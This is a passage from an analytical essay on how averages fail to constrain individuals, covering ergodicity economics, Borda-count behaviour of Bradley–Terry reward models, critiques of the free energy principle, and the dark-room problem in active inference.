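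His wider target is expected utility theory, the standard economic account of choice under risk. It assigns a utility to each level of wealth and recommends the option with the highest average utility. If utility is proportional to wealth, the theory recommends accepting the coin toss every time. Peters and Adamou object that an agent who follows this advice is almost certain to lose utility over time. They propose that people maximise long-run growth instead.

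Doctor, Wakker and Wang (2020) reply in *Economists' views on the ergodicity problem* that expected utility ranks probability distributions and applies even to a choice one person makes once. The ranking makes sense even if nobody receives the expected utility, and the theory assumes nothing about processes over time, ergodic or otherwise.

Growth rates can rank options badly. Suppose a person with $10,000 faces three rounds. Process A divides wealth by 1,000 every round, which leaves less than a cent. Process B multiplies wealth by 10 every round, except for a one in 10,000 chance each round of multiplying it by 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰. B leaves $10 million with a probability above 99.9 per cent. But in powers of ten, A's average growth rate is −3 a round and B's is about −19, so a rule that maximises growth would choose A.

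This example works because three rounds are far too few for the rare disaster to show up. Peters could answer that growth rates describe the long run, but he would then be conceding that a time average has a similar problem, since it can place almost no constraint on any short stretch of a history.

The theorists' reply seems right about expected utility. An agent whose utility is the logarithm of wealth refuses the coin toss, because each round would lower its expected utility by about 0.05. Peters and Adamou agree that maximising expected utility and maximising growth lead to the same choices when the utility function suits the way wealth changes, with logarithmic utility for multiplicative changes and linear utility for additive ones.

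If people maximise the growth of their wealth, they should become more cautious when gambles change from additive to multiplicative. Meder and colleagues reported such a shift in *Ergodicity-breaking reveals time optimal decision making in humans* (2019). Their subjects started with about $150 and made 312 choices between even-odds gambles of each kind, and the experimenters paid out the combined result of 10 choices picked at random. Doctor and colleagues point out that multiplicative gambles are harder to work out and that people tend to avoid risks they can't assess, so the shift need not show that anyone was maximising growth. Ford and Kay likewise argue in *The Limitations of Growth-Optimal Approaches to Decision Making Under Uncertainty* that a general theory of such decisions cannot leave out psychology.

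This dispute doesn't affect the arithmetic of the coin toss, which both sides accept. The mean can be 131 times the stake even when almost every player loses.

### One score for many people

Some averages run over people who want different things. To fit a reward model, developers usually show people pairs of answers and ask which they prefer, and the model then gives each answer a single score r. The standard method, the Bradley–Terry model, assumes that the chance of someone preferring answer a to answer b is

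1 / (1 + e^−(r(a) − r(b))).

The same scores have to serve everyone, including people who disagree. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that the fitted scores rank answers by Borda count, a voting rule that counts how many times someone prefers each answer to another. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons between randomly chosen pairs of answers, and scores that can take any value.

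*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) gives a short version of the argument. At the best fit, each answer's predicted win rate, averaged over its opponents, equals its actual win rate. An answer's predicted win rate rises with its score, so ranking answers by score also ranks them by actual win rate.

In a small vote based on a case in Siththaranjan and colleagues' proofs, ten people rank three answers from best to worst. Six rank them A, B, C; three rank them B, C, A; and one ranks them C, B, A.

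| Answer | Preferred to A | Preferred to B | Preferred to C | Borda total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| B | 4 | – | 9 | 13 |
| C | 4 | 1 | – | 5 |

B wins, although six of the ten people like A best and A beats each of the others by six votes to four. The fitted scores are about 1.17 for B, 1.03 for A and 0 for C. The model therefore predicts that people will prefer A to B 46 per cent of the time, but the true figure is 60 per cent. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) gives a similar example with five people, in which red wins although three prefer blue.

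B wins because nearly everyone finds it acceptable. Halpern and colleagues note that Borda count favours such compromises over answers that divide people, which may be what a developer wants. But the result also depends on which other answers are in the set. Without C, A would beat B. Suppose instead that someone adds a slightly worse copy of A, which all ten people rank just below the original. A's total rises to 22 and B's to 17, so A wins. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (2025) gives cases where standard training on human feedback is sensitive to near-copies. Language models produce many paraphrases of the same answer, so this could easily matter in practice.

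People can also gain by misreporting. In the original vote, if two of A's six supporters pretended to like B least, B would drop to 11 and A would win.

A ranking by Borda count can also differ from a ranking by average benefit, because comparisons record which answer someone prefers but not how strongly. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on college applications. Most of its users are well off and would rather not read about a grant for low-income students, so training teaches the chatbot to mention the grant less. The majority gains a little, while poorer students lose information they badly need.

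Comparisons alone cannot always show whether an answer helps users on average, however many are collected. Suppose half of users gain 3 from an answer and half lose 1, for a mean gain of 1. In a second population, half gain 1 and half lose 3, for a mean loss of 1. Both populations split evenly for and against the answer, so no method that uses only comparisons can tell them apart. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the learned ranking matches average utility if, roughly, people's departures from the average follow the same distribution for every answer, independently of one another. That condition fails when a few answers matter a great deal to a minority.

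They also tested the effect of mixing two standards. In a public dataset, people had judged half of the comparisons by which answer was more helpful and the other half by which was less harmful. A reward model trained only on the harmlessness judgements scored the harmful answer higher in 3.7 per cent of pairs when the prompts were designed to extract harmful content, compared with 52.4 per cent for a model trained only on helpfulness and 25.1 per cent for one trained on both. But the harmlessness model was no better than chance at picking the more helpful answer to ordinary prompts, so neither half of the data was enough alone.

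A partial remedy is to train models that estimate a range of scores for each answer. Ranking answers by the low end of that range instead of the mean cut one such model's harmful choices from 32.1 to 13.4 per cent without reducing its accuracy on helpfulness.

Real reward models match Borda count only approximately. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024) notes that the result needs unrestricted scores, and that no linear scoring rule can reproduce Borda count. Many developers also replace the votes on each pair with the majority's choice before fitting. Halpern and colleagues show that this gives a different voting rule, which counts the head-to-head majorities each answer wins and so would pick A. According to *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026), an answer that beats every other by a majority also comes first if a single person labels each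 comparison. But the "majority" on each pair may then be just one person's opinion.

### When an average does bind its members

An average constrains individual members under any of the following conditions, though some of them constrain more than others.

- **The average is at its limit.** A non-negative loss with a mean of zero leaves no room for failure, except in cases with no weight. The same holds for a score whose mean equals its ceiling.
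- **The spread is known to be small.** By Chebyshev's inequality, at most 1/k² of members lie k or more standard deviations from the mean. If the exam's mean loss and its standard deviation are both 0.01, a blank paper is 99 standard deviations out. At most one paper in about 9,800 could be blank, so among 1,000 pupils there are none.
- **Nothing forces a trade-off between members, and the optimisation is complete.** If every pupil has a separate tutor, the mean mark reaches its maximum only when each pupil's mark does, since raising any one mark would raise the mean. This fixes the marks but not how the pupils study, unless only one way of studying gives the best mark.
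- **Members compete for a shared resource, but only one division of it is best.** This was the case for the four pupils when each extra hour of tuition helped a pupil less than the one before.
- **Members pool their results.** Each then receives the average, or close to it, as in the large groups of players who split their money after every round.
- **The quantity is ergodic and the history is long.** One member's average over time then approaches the ensemble average, but any single round can still go badly.

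A designer can also limit the worst cases directly, for example by capping tail risk, but that is an extra requirement and does not follow from a good average.

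## Free energy as a description: the average flow and the single trajectory

The free energy principle averages over trajectories, but any real system follows only one. Friston and his colleagues began developing the principle around 2006 as an argument about brains and other living things, which must keep to a narrow range of states to survive. Since about 2013 it has been a mathematical claim about a broad class of random systems, living or not. *A Mathematical Walkthrough and Discussion of the Free Energy Principle* (Millidge, Seth and Buckley, 2021) derives the later version step by step and lists more than twenty assumptions behind it.

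### A system that has settled down

The derivation starts with a system whose state z changes by a predictable amount plus noise:

dz/dt = f(z) + ω.

Here z lists every variable, including those that describe the surroundings. The flow f gives the expected rate of change of z in each state, and ω is random noise whose strength depends on a matrix Γ. The flow depends only on the present state, so the past can affect the future only through its effect on the present value of z.

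After long enough, such a system may reach a steady state. Individual trajectories keep moving, but the probability p(z) of finding the system in any given state stops changing. For a person, p would be high at a body temperature of 37°C and very low at 45°C. The surprisal of a state is ℑ(z) = −log p(z), and at the steady state the flow takes the form

f(z) = (Q − Γ)∇ℑ(z).

The gradient ∇ℑ points towards higher surprisal. The Γ part of the flow pushes the system the other way, towards more probable states, offsetting the noise that would otherwise scatter it. The Q part, called the solenoidal flow, runs at right angles to the gradient, so it moves the system without changing its surprisal.

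Millidge and colleagues compare the solenoidal flow to stirring a cup of coffee after the cream has mixed in completely. The mixture stays even but keeps moving in one direction as long as someone supplies the energy, much as organisms need a constant supply of energy to maintain their steady state. The cream is just as evenly mixed if the person stirs clockwise, anticlockwise or not at all. The steady state therefore underdetermines the flow, even before free energy is introduced. Systems with the same steady state, and so the same average surprisal, can circulate in opposite directions.

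### Inside, outside and the boundary

The next step is to divide the variables into four groups. For a bacterium, the external states y describe its surroundings and the internal states x describe its interior. Sensory states s, such as those of its receptors, and active states a, such as those of its flagella, lie between the two. The flow of the external and sensory states can depend on y, s and a, but not directly on x. The flow of the active and internal states can depend on s, a and x, but not directly on y.

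The sensory and active states together form the blanket b. The principle requires them to be a Markov blanket, which means that

p(y, x | b) = p(y | b) p(x | b).

In other words, someone who knows the state of the blanket learns nothing more about the surroundings by looking inside. This is a condition on probabilities, and the division into four groups does not guarantee it. In Millidge and colleagues' example, water seeps through a cell wall. Every molecule that crosses must pass through the wall, yet the concentrations on its two sides become correlated over time. Conversely, two neighbouring patches of gas at equilibrium exchange molecules directly, but the small random changes in their densities are uncorrelated.

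Each blanket state b has a most likely external state, m_y(b), and a most likely internal state, m_x(b). If a smooth, invertible function σ links the two, so that m_y = σ(m_x), an observer can read the internal state as an estimate of the external one, much as they can read a thermometer's mercury as an estimate of the room's temperature. Aguilera and colleagues find that many linear systems have such a function, whether or not they have a Markov blanket.

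### Where free energy comes in

The internal state can now stand for a belief q about the surroundings, usually a normal distribution centred on the estimate. Adding the error of this belief to the surprisal of the blanket state gives the variational free energy:

F = −log p(b) + KL(q(y) ‖ p(y | b)).

Suppose a bacterium's receptors bind sugar 20 per cent of the time, and that when they do, food lies ahead 80 per cent of the time. The surprisal of binding is −ln 0.2, or about 1.61. If the bacterium's internal state encodes even odds of food, the divergence is about 0.22 and the free energy is 1.83. Correcting the belief to 80 per cent reduces the free energy to 1.61, the lowest value any belief can give. To reduce it further, the bacterium would have to act, for example by swimming to where its receptors are in a more usual state.

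Surprisal is hard to calculate because p(b) is a sum over every possible state of the surroundings. Free energy avoids this sum. It also equals the average under q of log q(y) − log p(y, b), which requires only the joint probability of causes and sensations. Friston and his colleagues take that joint probability from the steady-state distribution, which they treat as the system's model of its world.

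Millidge and colleagues separate two versions of the result. In the first, the theorist stipulates that the belief is always correct, so the divergence is zero, free energy equals surprisal, and the downhill part of the flow lowers free energy by definition. They grant that this may look like sleight of hand, and it adds little to the formula for f beyond a new name for surprisal. The second, more ambitious version claims that the most likely internal state, m_x(b), moves down the free energy gradient as the blanket changes, as if the system were updating an estimate of its surroundings. The dispute is mostly about this second claim.

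### How many systems qualify

Aguilera and colleagues divide the argument for the second version into two steps. The first links the average flow to the gradient of free energy, and the second links the average flow to what the system does. They examine both steps in linear systems with weak couplings, where they can calculate everything by hand.

The first move requires a Markov blanket and no solenoidal coupling between the four groups of variables. For example, circulation may run within the surroundings or within the interior, but not between either of them and the blanket.

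The blanket condition nearly holds when couplings are weak. A blanket state that influences both the outside and the inside leaves a small direct link between them, proportional to the product of the two influences. If each influence is 0.1, this link is about 0.0025, on a scale where each variable's own entry is 1.

The condition on circulation is much harder to meet. To first order, it requires any two groups of states to influence each other equally. But the four-way division rules out any direct effect of the surroundings on the active states, so the active states can have no direct effect on the surroundings either. For the same reason, the sensory states cannot directly affect the interior. The groups therefore form a chain from surroundings to sensory states to active states to interior, with equal influence both ways along each link. Few organisms are likely to meet this condition,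 since most act on their surroundings differently from how their surroundings act on them.

A 2021 paper by Friston, Da Costa and Parr relaxes the condition by allowing circulation between the surroundings and the sensory states, and between the active states and the interior. This doesn't restore either of the missing effects, and Aguilera and colleagues could not see how the relaxed version connects to free energy. Millidge and colleagues are less concerned about the extra circulation, because they expect it to change the route a system takes without moving the minimum of its free energy.

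Millidge and colleagues are less comfortable with the assumption that the surroundings are also at a steady state. A person can fly around the world while their body temperature hardly changes. X-rays reach neurons without passing through the senses, and every organism eventually dies. They suggest treating the principle as a local theory that is approximately true over limited periods, but add that nobody had yet shown how well its conclusions hold when the assumptions are slightly wrong.

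### From the average flow to behaviour

Suppose a system does meet the conditions. The average flow of the external states, written ⟨f_y⟩_b, is the mean of f_y over all trajectories that currently share the blanket state b.

Some averaging of this kind is harmless. *A free energy principle for a particular physics* (2019), Friston's monograph, notes that the flow of the external states does not depend on the internal states, so averaging over the internal states leaves it unchanged. The second move requires averaging over the external states too. These do affect their own flow, but the averaged flow depends only on b.

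The literal, or strict, reading of the principle requires that

dm_y(b)/dt ≈ ⟨f_y⟩_b.

The left side is the rate at which the most likely external state changes as the blanket changes, and the right side is an average rate of change. If the two were equal, m_y would follow the free energy gradient, and the result would also apply to the most likely internal state through the function σ.

On the weaker reading, only the average flow points down the gradient. Friston, Da Costa and Parr wrote that the interpretation as inference "emerges only in expectation", and gave the example of experimenters who average the brain's responses to many repetitions of a stimulus. This reading no longer needs the equation above, but it needs a new function to link the inside to the outside, because the old one connects most likely states and average flows are generally related differently. Such a function exists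 for linear systems, but nonlinear systems may not have a unique one.

### Two variables

To test both readings, Aguilera and colleagues used a system with one external variable, y, and one blanket variable, b:

dy/dt = −y + 1.2b + noise

db/dt = −y − b + noise.

For example, let y be how far a pupil's marks are above their usual level and b how far the pupil's weekly tuition is above its usual level, both in arbitrary units. Tuition raises marks, high marks lead the school to cut tuition, and both drift back to normal when undisturbed. After a disturbance, y and b spiral back towards zero.

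At the steady state, the flow removes variance as fast as the noise adds it. The Lyapunov equation, JΣ + ΣJᵀ + 2Γ = 0, expresses this balance, where J holds the four coefficients above, Σ holds the variances and covariance, and Γ is the identity matrix. With c for the covariance of y and b, it gives

var(y) = 1 + 1.2c,

var(b) = 1 − c,

1.2 var(b) − var(y) − 2c = 0.

Substituting the first two equations into the third gives 0.2 − 4.4c = 0, so c is 1/22, or about 0.045. The variance of y is about 1.05 and the variance of b is about 0.95, although Aguilera and colleagues appear to have printed these two values in the opposite order.

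The average of y among pupils with tuition b is m = b · c/var(b) = b/21. Tuition and marks are almost uncorrelated because pupils get tuition when their marks are low, and the tuition then raises their marks.

The average flow of y for a given b is −m + 1.2b. Since b = 21m, this equals **+24.2m**.

The rate of change of m is 1/21 that of b. The expected rate for b is −m − b, which is −22m, so the expected rate for m is −22m/21, or about −1.05m. On the strict reading these two rates should be roughly equal, but they have opposite signs.

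Both answers are correct, but they address different questions. Pupils who now have one extra unit of tuition have marks that average only 0.048 above normal but are rising at an average rate of 1.15. This rate is the average flow, which follows the same pupils from one moment to the next. As their marks improve, the school cuts their tuition. Each time b changes, m becomes the average mark of a different group, in this case everyone with the new, smaller amount of tuition. That group's average is slightly lower, so m falls while these pupils' own marks rise.

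The actual system always returns towards zero, so the average flow is not the law that m obeys. If it were, m would grow at a rate of 24.2 times its own value and be about 32 billion times larger after one unit of time.

The average flow does correctly predict how fast these pupils' marks rise at first. On average, the marks then peak at about 0.39 after 0.7 units of time and drop below normal after about 2.8. The average flow given b doesn't determine this later course, which depends on how y and b affect each other from one moment to the next.

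Pupils' flows vary a good deal around the average. Among those with one extra unit of tuition, a pupil whose marks are 1 below normal has a flow of +2.2, while one whose marks are 2 above normal has a flow of −0.8. About 13 per cent of the group have negative flows, although the average is 1.15. After one unit of time, the first pupil can expect tuition 0.47 above normal and the second 0.43 below. They started with the same b but different values of y, which carries the effect of everything that happened to them earlier, and averaging over y discards that history.

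### How much the example proves

The figure of 24 is large only because m is close to zero, and a small change to the system can reverse its sign, as Aguilera and colleagues acknowledge. The table gives the same calculation for two other pairs of coefficients.

| Effect of b on y | Effect of y on b | m | Average flow of y | Expected change in m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | −1 | b/21 | +24.2m | −1.05m |
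| 0.8 | −1 | −b/19 | −16.2m | −0.95m |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | b/2 | 0 | −0.75m |

A more serious weakness is that the original example has a solenoidal coupling of 1.1 between y and b, where the principle allows none. A defender could therefore reply that the principle never applied to the example.

The last row of the table answers this objection. When the two effects are equal, there is no solenoidal coupling, and the average flow is −0.5b + 0.5b, or zero. The signs are no longer opposite, but the strict reading still fails because m is still expected to shrink.

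The same thing happens in any linear system that meets the condition. The average flow is then proportional to the slope of surprisal at the most likely external state, where the slope is zero by definition. So the average flow agrees with the free energy gradient, but only because both vanish. Aguilera and colleagues note this zero for weak couplings. It seems to me<br>

 a more damaging result than the reversed signs, because it concerns the systems to which the principle is supposed to apply.

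Aguilera and colleagues also simulated systems with six variables and random couplings of size 0.1. They summed the average flow over time and compared the total with the actual trajectory of m_y. The total drifted like a random walk while m_y did not, even when they reduced the noise to a thousandth. They found that, to first order in the couplings, the strict reading holds only if there is no noise and the blanket has no effect on the surroundings, which means an organism in such a system could observe its environment but never change it.

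### Testing the comparison with fitness

Aguilera and colleagues apply their comparison with evolution to the weaker reading. They call the claim about average fitness "a largely uninformative statement for describing the behaviour of an individual organism" and add that an organism that worked out at every moment how to maximise its fitness would probably behave quite unlike any real one.

The comparison fits the spread among the pupils well, because someone who knows only that the average flow is 1.15 cannot tell whether a particular pupil's marks will rise or fall.

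It fits the conflict between +24.2m and −1.05m less well. A rise in a population's mean fitness is real whatever happens to its members. In the two-variable system, the mistake is to confuse an average rate of change with the rate of change of an average, which is wrong even if one cares only about averages. Calculating the right quantity corrects the mistake, but individual trajectories would vary just as much.

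The two averages also have different kinds of members. A biologist can count the organisms in a population and their offspring, but only one of the trajectories ever happens. Experimenters who repeat a stimulus many times do get something close to an ensemble, so the averaged brain response is a real measurement. But that response covers the whole course after a common starting point, like the pupils' rise to 0.39 and later decline, whereas the average flow at the start gives only its initial slope.

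Millidge and Buckley, who co-wrote the critique, are more hopeful about averages in their walkthrough with Seth. Millidge and colleagues think that the theory of evolution describes only average changes in populations and that it has still been highly fruitful. They leave open whether the weaker reading of the free energy principle could be as fruitful.

A theory of averages can be useful for prediction. Suppose that 1 per cent of a bacterial population resists an antibiotic, and that resistant cells leave twice as many descendants per generation as the rest. After ten generations, about 91 per cent of the population will be resistant. A biologist who has measured the twofold advantage in one experiment can predict this result in another without knowing the fate of any one cell. Whether selection maximises fitness in general is a separate question.

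The free energy principle has no obvious equivalent to that measured advantage. Millidge and colleagues explain that it does not naturally lend itself to predicting how a system will behave, because one must already know the system's dynamics to identify its free energy. They compare it to Noether's theorem, which links each symmetry of a physical system to a conserved quantity. No experiment could refute the theorem, because it is mathematics, but it would be useless if real systems lacked symmetries. The principle is likewise a way to interpret systems that meet its conditions, and the empirical question is whether brains and organisms do. A designer can reverse the process by choosing a steady state and building dynamics that reach it, but free energy is then a design objective rather than a description.

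The comparison with fitness doesn't show that averages are uninformative. Evolutionary theory can predict population averages because biologists can measure fitness differences separately from the outcomes they want to predict. For the free energy principle to make similar predictions, someone would need to estimate a system's free energy from one set of observations and use it to predict another.

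### A reply about notation

Two replies from 2022 accept most of the mathematics. Ramstead and Sakthivadivel (2022), in *Some Minimal Notes on Notation and Minima*, agree that the average of a flow is not in general the flow of an average, and that many core papers seem to equate them. They trace the confusion to an equation in a 2020 paper by Parr, Da Costa and Friston that is missing the brackets marking one side as an average. In their view, the free energy principle never depended on the two being equal, so the fact that they generally differ does not undermine it.

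That rules out the strict reading, but the problem may go beyond notation. Aguilera and colleagues point out that the same papers also describe the equation in words as the rate of change of the most likely states. The step that takes the result from outside to inside also relies on this description, so if the brackets are added, that step needs a new justification.

Ramstead and Sakthivadivel also object that Aguilera and colleagues expect too much of the free energy gradient. The gradients that govern the external and internal states share a minimum, but the two sides need not approach it in the same way. Ramstead and Sakthivadivel illustrate this with two patterns of arrows on a plane. In the first, every arrow points straight at the origin. Turning each arrow through 90 degrees gives the second, in which the arrows circle the origin. The patterns are related by a linear rule and are both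 zero at the origin, but they describe different motions.

The illustration is correct, but a system that followed the second pattern would circle for ever and never get closer to the origin. If all we know is that two gradients vanish at the same place, we can't infer that a system will reach that place, let alone how.

They conclude modestly that the principle does not settle whether systems really minimise free energy or can merely be described that way. Nor does it settle whether they minimise it or just tend towards a state where it happens to be lowest. This is the weakest form of as-if optimisation, like that of the hanging chain. The position is defensible, but holding it means giving up the suggestion that free energy explains why an organism does one thing and not another.

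### Whole paths in place of states

The second reply, Sakthivadivel's *Regarding Flows Under the Free Energy Principle* (2022), is more constructive. He accepts that a version of the principle based on probabilities of states is unsuitable for some simple systems, and proposes using probabilities of whole paths instead. He notes that the 2019 monograph already tended towards this approach and that two papers from 2022, one led by Friston, take it further.

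He explains the failure in linear systems by saying that, on average, they settle to a fixed point. Such a system "matches" its most likely state by decaying towards it, he says, but does not "track" a most likely state that moves. Free energy therefore adds little, and he argues that this is no defect, because linear systems are not interesting and the principle is meant for things that maintain a separate identity. He also says that a handful of simulated trajectories, like those Aguilera and colleagues plotted, are not representative of what the principle describes.

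Sakthivadivel builds the path-based version using the principle of maximum calibre, proposed by the physicist E. T. Jaynes. He requires the average of the paths at each time t to equal a given function C(t). He then chooses the probability distribution over paths that has the highest entropy among those satisfying this constraint, because it assumes the least beyond the constraint. If the time steps are independent, this distribution is a product with one factor per step, each with its own most likely state. He conjectures that this can be read as a system that infers where its most likely state will be next and then moves towards it.

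He also expects paths to help with the boundary. A system's path would have to be independent of its environment in the appropriate sense, and the absence of solenoidal coupling would be a special case of this requirement. If so, the objection that few systems qualify would be much weaker. He sketches this idea but does not prove it.

Describing a system by its paths is a sensible response to the loss of history. In the two-variable system, such a description would separate the two pupils with equal tuition, because their paths start from different marks and their most likely futures differ. The simplified formula in Sakthivadivel's comment would not separate them. He assumes independent steps to keep the notation short, so where a path has been doesn't affect where it goes next. A full version would have to restore the dependence between steps.

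His argument that the principle does not cover linear systems is harder to accept. Aguilera and colleagues chose these systems because the principle's own derivation relies on normal distributions, which arise mainly in linear systems, and because they allow exact calculation. They expect nonlinearity to make the problem worse by adding further couplings between inside and outside. Both sides cite 2021 work on chaotic oscillators as a sign that some nonlinear systems may satisfy the conditions, but Aguilera and colleagues are sceptical that this holds in general.

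Even a complete path-based theory would not determine single trajectories. Sakthivadivel's constraint fixes only the average path, and maximising entropy then spreads probability as widely as the constraint allows. He concedes that samples can be unrepresentative, and an organism's life is a single sample, so it may differ from the average path.

Noise limits how well any such theory could predict a single trajectory. Suppose we know both variables exactly for the pupil whose marks are 1 below normal and whose tuition is 1 above. Over the next tenth of a unit of time, we expect the marks to rise by about 0.2. But the noise over that period has a standard deviation of about 0.4, so the marks will fall in roughly three cases out of ten. The most likely path predicts a particular trajectory well only when the noise is small compared with the flow.

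## Free energy as a goal: agents built to minimise surprise

Even if free energy is little help in predicting what an existing organism will do, an engineer can build an agent that calculates free energy and picks actions to reduce it. This approach is called active inference, because the agent lowers free energy through action as well as perception. Like the headteacher pursuing her mean mark, the agent compares its options at each decision. Free energy therefore guides every choice the agent makes, whereas an average flow describes only what many trajectories do together.

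Like the bacterium, an agent whose beliefs are already accurate can lower its free energy only by seeking less surprising states. The simplest such agent minimises its average surprisal.

### The dark room

Suppose an agent sees sight s with probability p(s). In bits, the surprisal of that sight is −log₂ p(s). If the process is ergodic, then over a long life the agent spends a share p(s) of its time looking at s, and its average surprisal approaches

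H = −Σ p(s) log₂ p(s),

which is the entropy of what it sees. Without ergodicity the two can differ. Suppose half of all agents spend their lives in a dark room and half in a bright room with eight equally likely sights. The entropy of what they see, taken together, is 2.5 bits. Measured against the same pooled probabilities, an agent in the dark always has a surprisal of 1 bit and an agent in the light always has 4, so nobody lives at the average.

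Suppose a single agent can choose its room. Each sight in the bright room has probability 1/8 and so carries 3 bits of surprise. In the dark room the agent always sees the same thing, which carries 0 bits. An agent that minimises entropy should therefore enter the dark room and never leave. People and most animals don't behave like this, and the puzzle is known as the dark-room problem.

Hunger need not drive a surprise-minimising agent out of a dark room. The psychologists Sun and Firestone (2020) point out in *The Dark Room Problem* that hunger in such a room is highly predictable, so an agent that foresees itself growing hungrier until it dies is not surprised as this happens.

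### What a fixed prior does

*Free-Energy Minimization and the Dark-Room Problem* (Friston, Thornton and Clark, 2012) gives the standard reply as a conversation between a physicist, an information theorist and a philosopher. Friston, the physicist, argues that surprise depends on the model m that an agent brings to its sensations, so the relevant quantity is H(s | m), not H(s). An agent whose model predicts a stimulating environment will find a dark room surprising and leave, while animals that have evolved to live in caves will stay.

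Suppose the agent has a fixed prior that gives darkness a probability of 0.001 and shares the rest equally among the eight sights. Darkness now costs about 10 bits and each sight about 3, so the agent prefers the bright room. In general, if an agent sees the distribution p and has the prior m, its average surprisal is

H(p) + KL(p ‖ m).

The dark room still has no entropy, but its divergence from the prior is 10 bits.

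The instruction is still to minimise average surprisal, and the behaviour has reversed only because the prior changed. An agent whose prior gave darkness a probability of 0.999 would stay in the dark, because each sight would have a surprisal of about 13 bits.

The prior must also stay fixed. Suppose an agent updates its probabilities by counting, and starts as if it had already made 1,000 observations, one of them dark. After about 124 more moments in the dark, it would find darkness no more surprising than any one of the sights, and it would have less and less reason to leave.

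A fixed prior gets the agent out of the dark but gives it no reason to explore. If the prior makes the eight sights equally likely, an agent that stares at one of them forever has the same average surprisal, 3 bits, as one that keeps looking around the room. If the prior made one sight slightly more likely than the others, staring at it would be the only optimal behaviour.

### Where the prior comes from

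Thornton, the information theorist in the conversation, argues that almost any behaviour counts as reducing surprise unless something determines how agents assign probabilities. He imagines four camera robots filming a football match, all of which minimise surprise but assign probabilities differently. When a pink blob appears in the corner of the picture, one robot crashes into a barrier while trying to sharpen the blob's edge. Another does nothing. A third wanders off and settles in front of a tartan flag, and the last recognises an elephant on the pitch and flees.

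Friston answers that only one model has the lowest average free energy in a given environment, and that evolution or a designer would select it. The philosopher Clark doubts this because many species share the same woodland, and because someone must choose a task and a period before comparing them.

Friston's answer could also bring back the original problem. If both rooms are available, an agent that expects darkness and stays in the dark room has the lowest possible average surprisal. He allows such agents only where they can survive, but then survival selects the prior, and low surprise follows from having the right one. In a paper with colleagues, Friston calls this tautology deliberate and compares it to the one in natural selection, where organisms exist because they are fit and are fit because they exist. He adds that some people consider fitness and negative free energy to be the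 same thing. None of this would help an engineer choose an agent's prior.

Sun and Firestone think that explanations of behaviour based on an agent's predictions about itself are either false or trivially true. If people leave dark rooms because they predict they won't linger, one could equally say that they dance because they predict they won't stay still. The psychologist B. F. Skinner faced a similar objection when he explained unrewarded behaviour as "self-reinforcement".

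In *Controlled Optimism*, Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark (2020) reply that organisms hold some optimistic predictions with great confidence, such as having adequate blood glucose, and act to make them true. They consider the account testable because once a theorist specifies an organism, its niche and its initial expectations, everything else must follow from minimising long-term prediction error.

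In a second letter, *Optimism and Pessimism in the Predictive Brain* (2020), Sun and Firestone add a drip and a thermostat to the dark room so that it meets every bodily expectation. People would still want to leave. A theorist could add predictions about friends and hikes, but to know which predictions are optimistic, she must already know what the person wants. Pessimistic predictions are even harder to explain. Someone who expects to drink too much tonight may take less cash to try to make her own prediction false.

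These objections matter little to engineers, who write the prior themselves, just as they might write a reward. They matter more when the aim is to explain organisms. The test that Van de Cruys and colleagues propose works only if someone can establish an organism's initial expectations without inferring them from the behaviour they are supposed to explain.

### Expected free energy

To plan ahead, an agent has to score actions whose results it hasn't yet observed. Active inference agents usually do this with expected free energy, G. Let Q(o | π) be the observations o that the agent predicts if it follows policy π, let P(o) be its preferred observations, and let x be the hidden state of the world. Then

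G(π) = KL(Q(o | π) ‖ P(o)) + E[H(o | x)].

The first term, called risk, measures how far the predicted observations depart from the preferred ones. The second, called ambiguity, is the uncertainty about observations that would remain if the agent knew the hidden state. The entropy of the predicted observations is the sum of this ambiguity and the information they are expected to give about x. So, if the agent's inferences are accurate, the formula is equivalent to

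G(π) = −E[log P(o)] − information gain.

An agent that minimises G therefore looks for preferred observations and also for informative ones.

Advocates had argued that a system which minimises free energy must expect to go on doing so, and must therefore choose policies with low expected free energy. Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley (2020), in *Whence the Expected Free Energy?*, checked this by extending the ordinary definition to future observations. The result, which they call the free energy of the future, is an upper bound on expected surprisal, much as ordinary free energy is on surprisal. It differs from expected free energy:

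expected free energy = free energy of the future − information gain.

So the drive to explore is present "by construction" and does not follow from minimising free energy. Subtracting the information gain also normally puts expected free energy below expected surprisal, so an agent can lower expected free energy without lowering surprisal.

Millidge and colleagues go further and say that the free energy of the future discourages exploration, because information gain appears in it with a positive sign when they split it into accuracy and complexity. This seems too strong, because the accuracy term can also change with information. If the agent's preferences enter its model as they do for expected free energy, the free energy of the future is the expected surprisal, which neither rewards nor penalises information.

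As a replacement, they propose the free energy of the expected future, which is the divergence between the futures an agent predicts and those it prefers. It contains the same information gain, but under the same assumptions it reduces to risk alone. The table compares the measures, in bits, for the agent that gives darkness a probability of 0.001. The agent can now also look at a sign that shows one of the eight sights to indicate which of eight drawers holds a key.

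| Option | Expected surprisal | Information gain | Expected free energy | Free energy of the expected future |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sit in the dark | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Stare at one familiar sight | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Watch a screen that shows the eight sights at random | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Read the sign | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

Only expected free energy favours the sign over the random screen. The proposed replacement rates the two equally, because both produce the preferred distribution of observations. Millidge and colleagues mention that their measure draws agents towards uncertain observations, but they count this as extra exploration.

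Curiosity alone would not make every agent leave the dark room. Here it is worth at most 3 bits, while an agent that gives darkness a probability of 0.999 would incur about 13 bits of surprise by reading the sign. *Free-energy minimization in joint agent-environment systems* claims that expected free energy "elegantly solves" the dark-room problem, but its explanation, that humans don't expect to spend long in dark rooms, again relies on the fixed prior.

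The same three researchers also joined Anil Seth in replying to Sun and Firestone. Their reply, *Curious Inferences* (Seth, Millidge and colleagues, 2020), argues that agents which minimise free energy over the long run become curious, and that the terms responsible "arise naturally" from the mathematics. This is compatible with the other paper only in a limited sense. Information gain follows from adopting expected free energy, but adopting it needs a separate justification. Sun and Firestone also ask how long the long run is, and note that a terminally ill patient who takes a last exciting trip will hardly make up for the surprise through better predictions. A 2026 paper still asks the theoretical question in its title, *What Type of Inference is Active Inference?*

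### Surprise as the only reward

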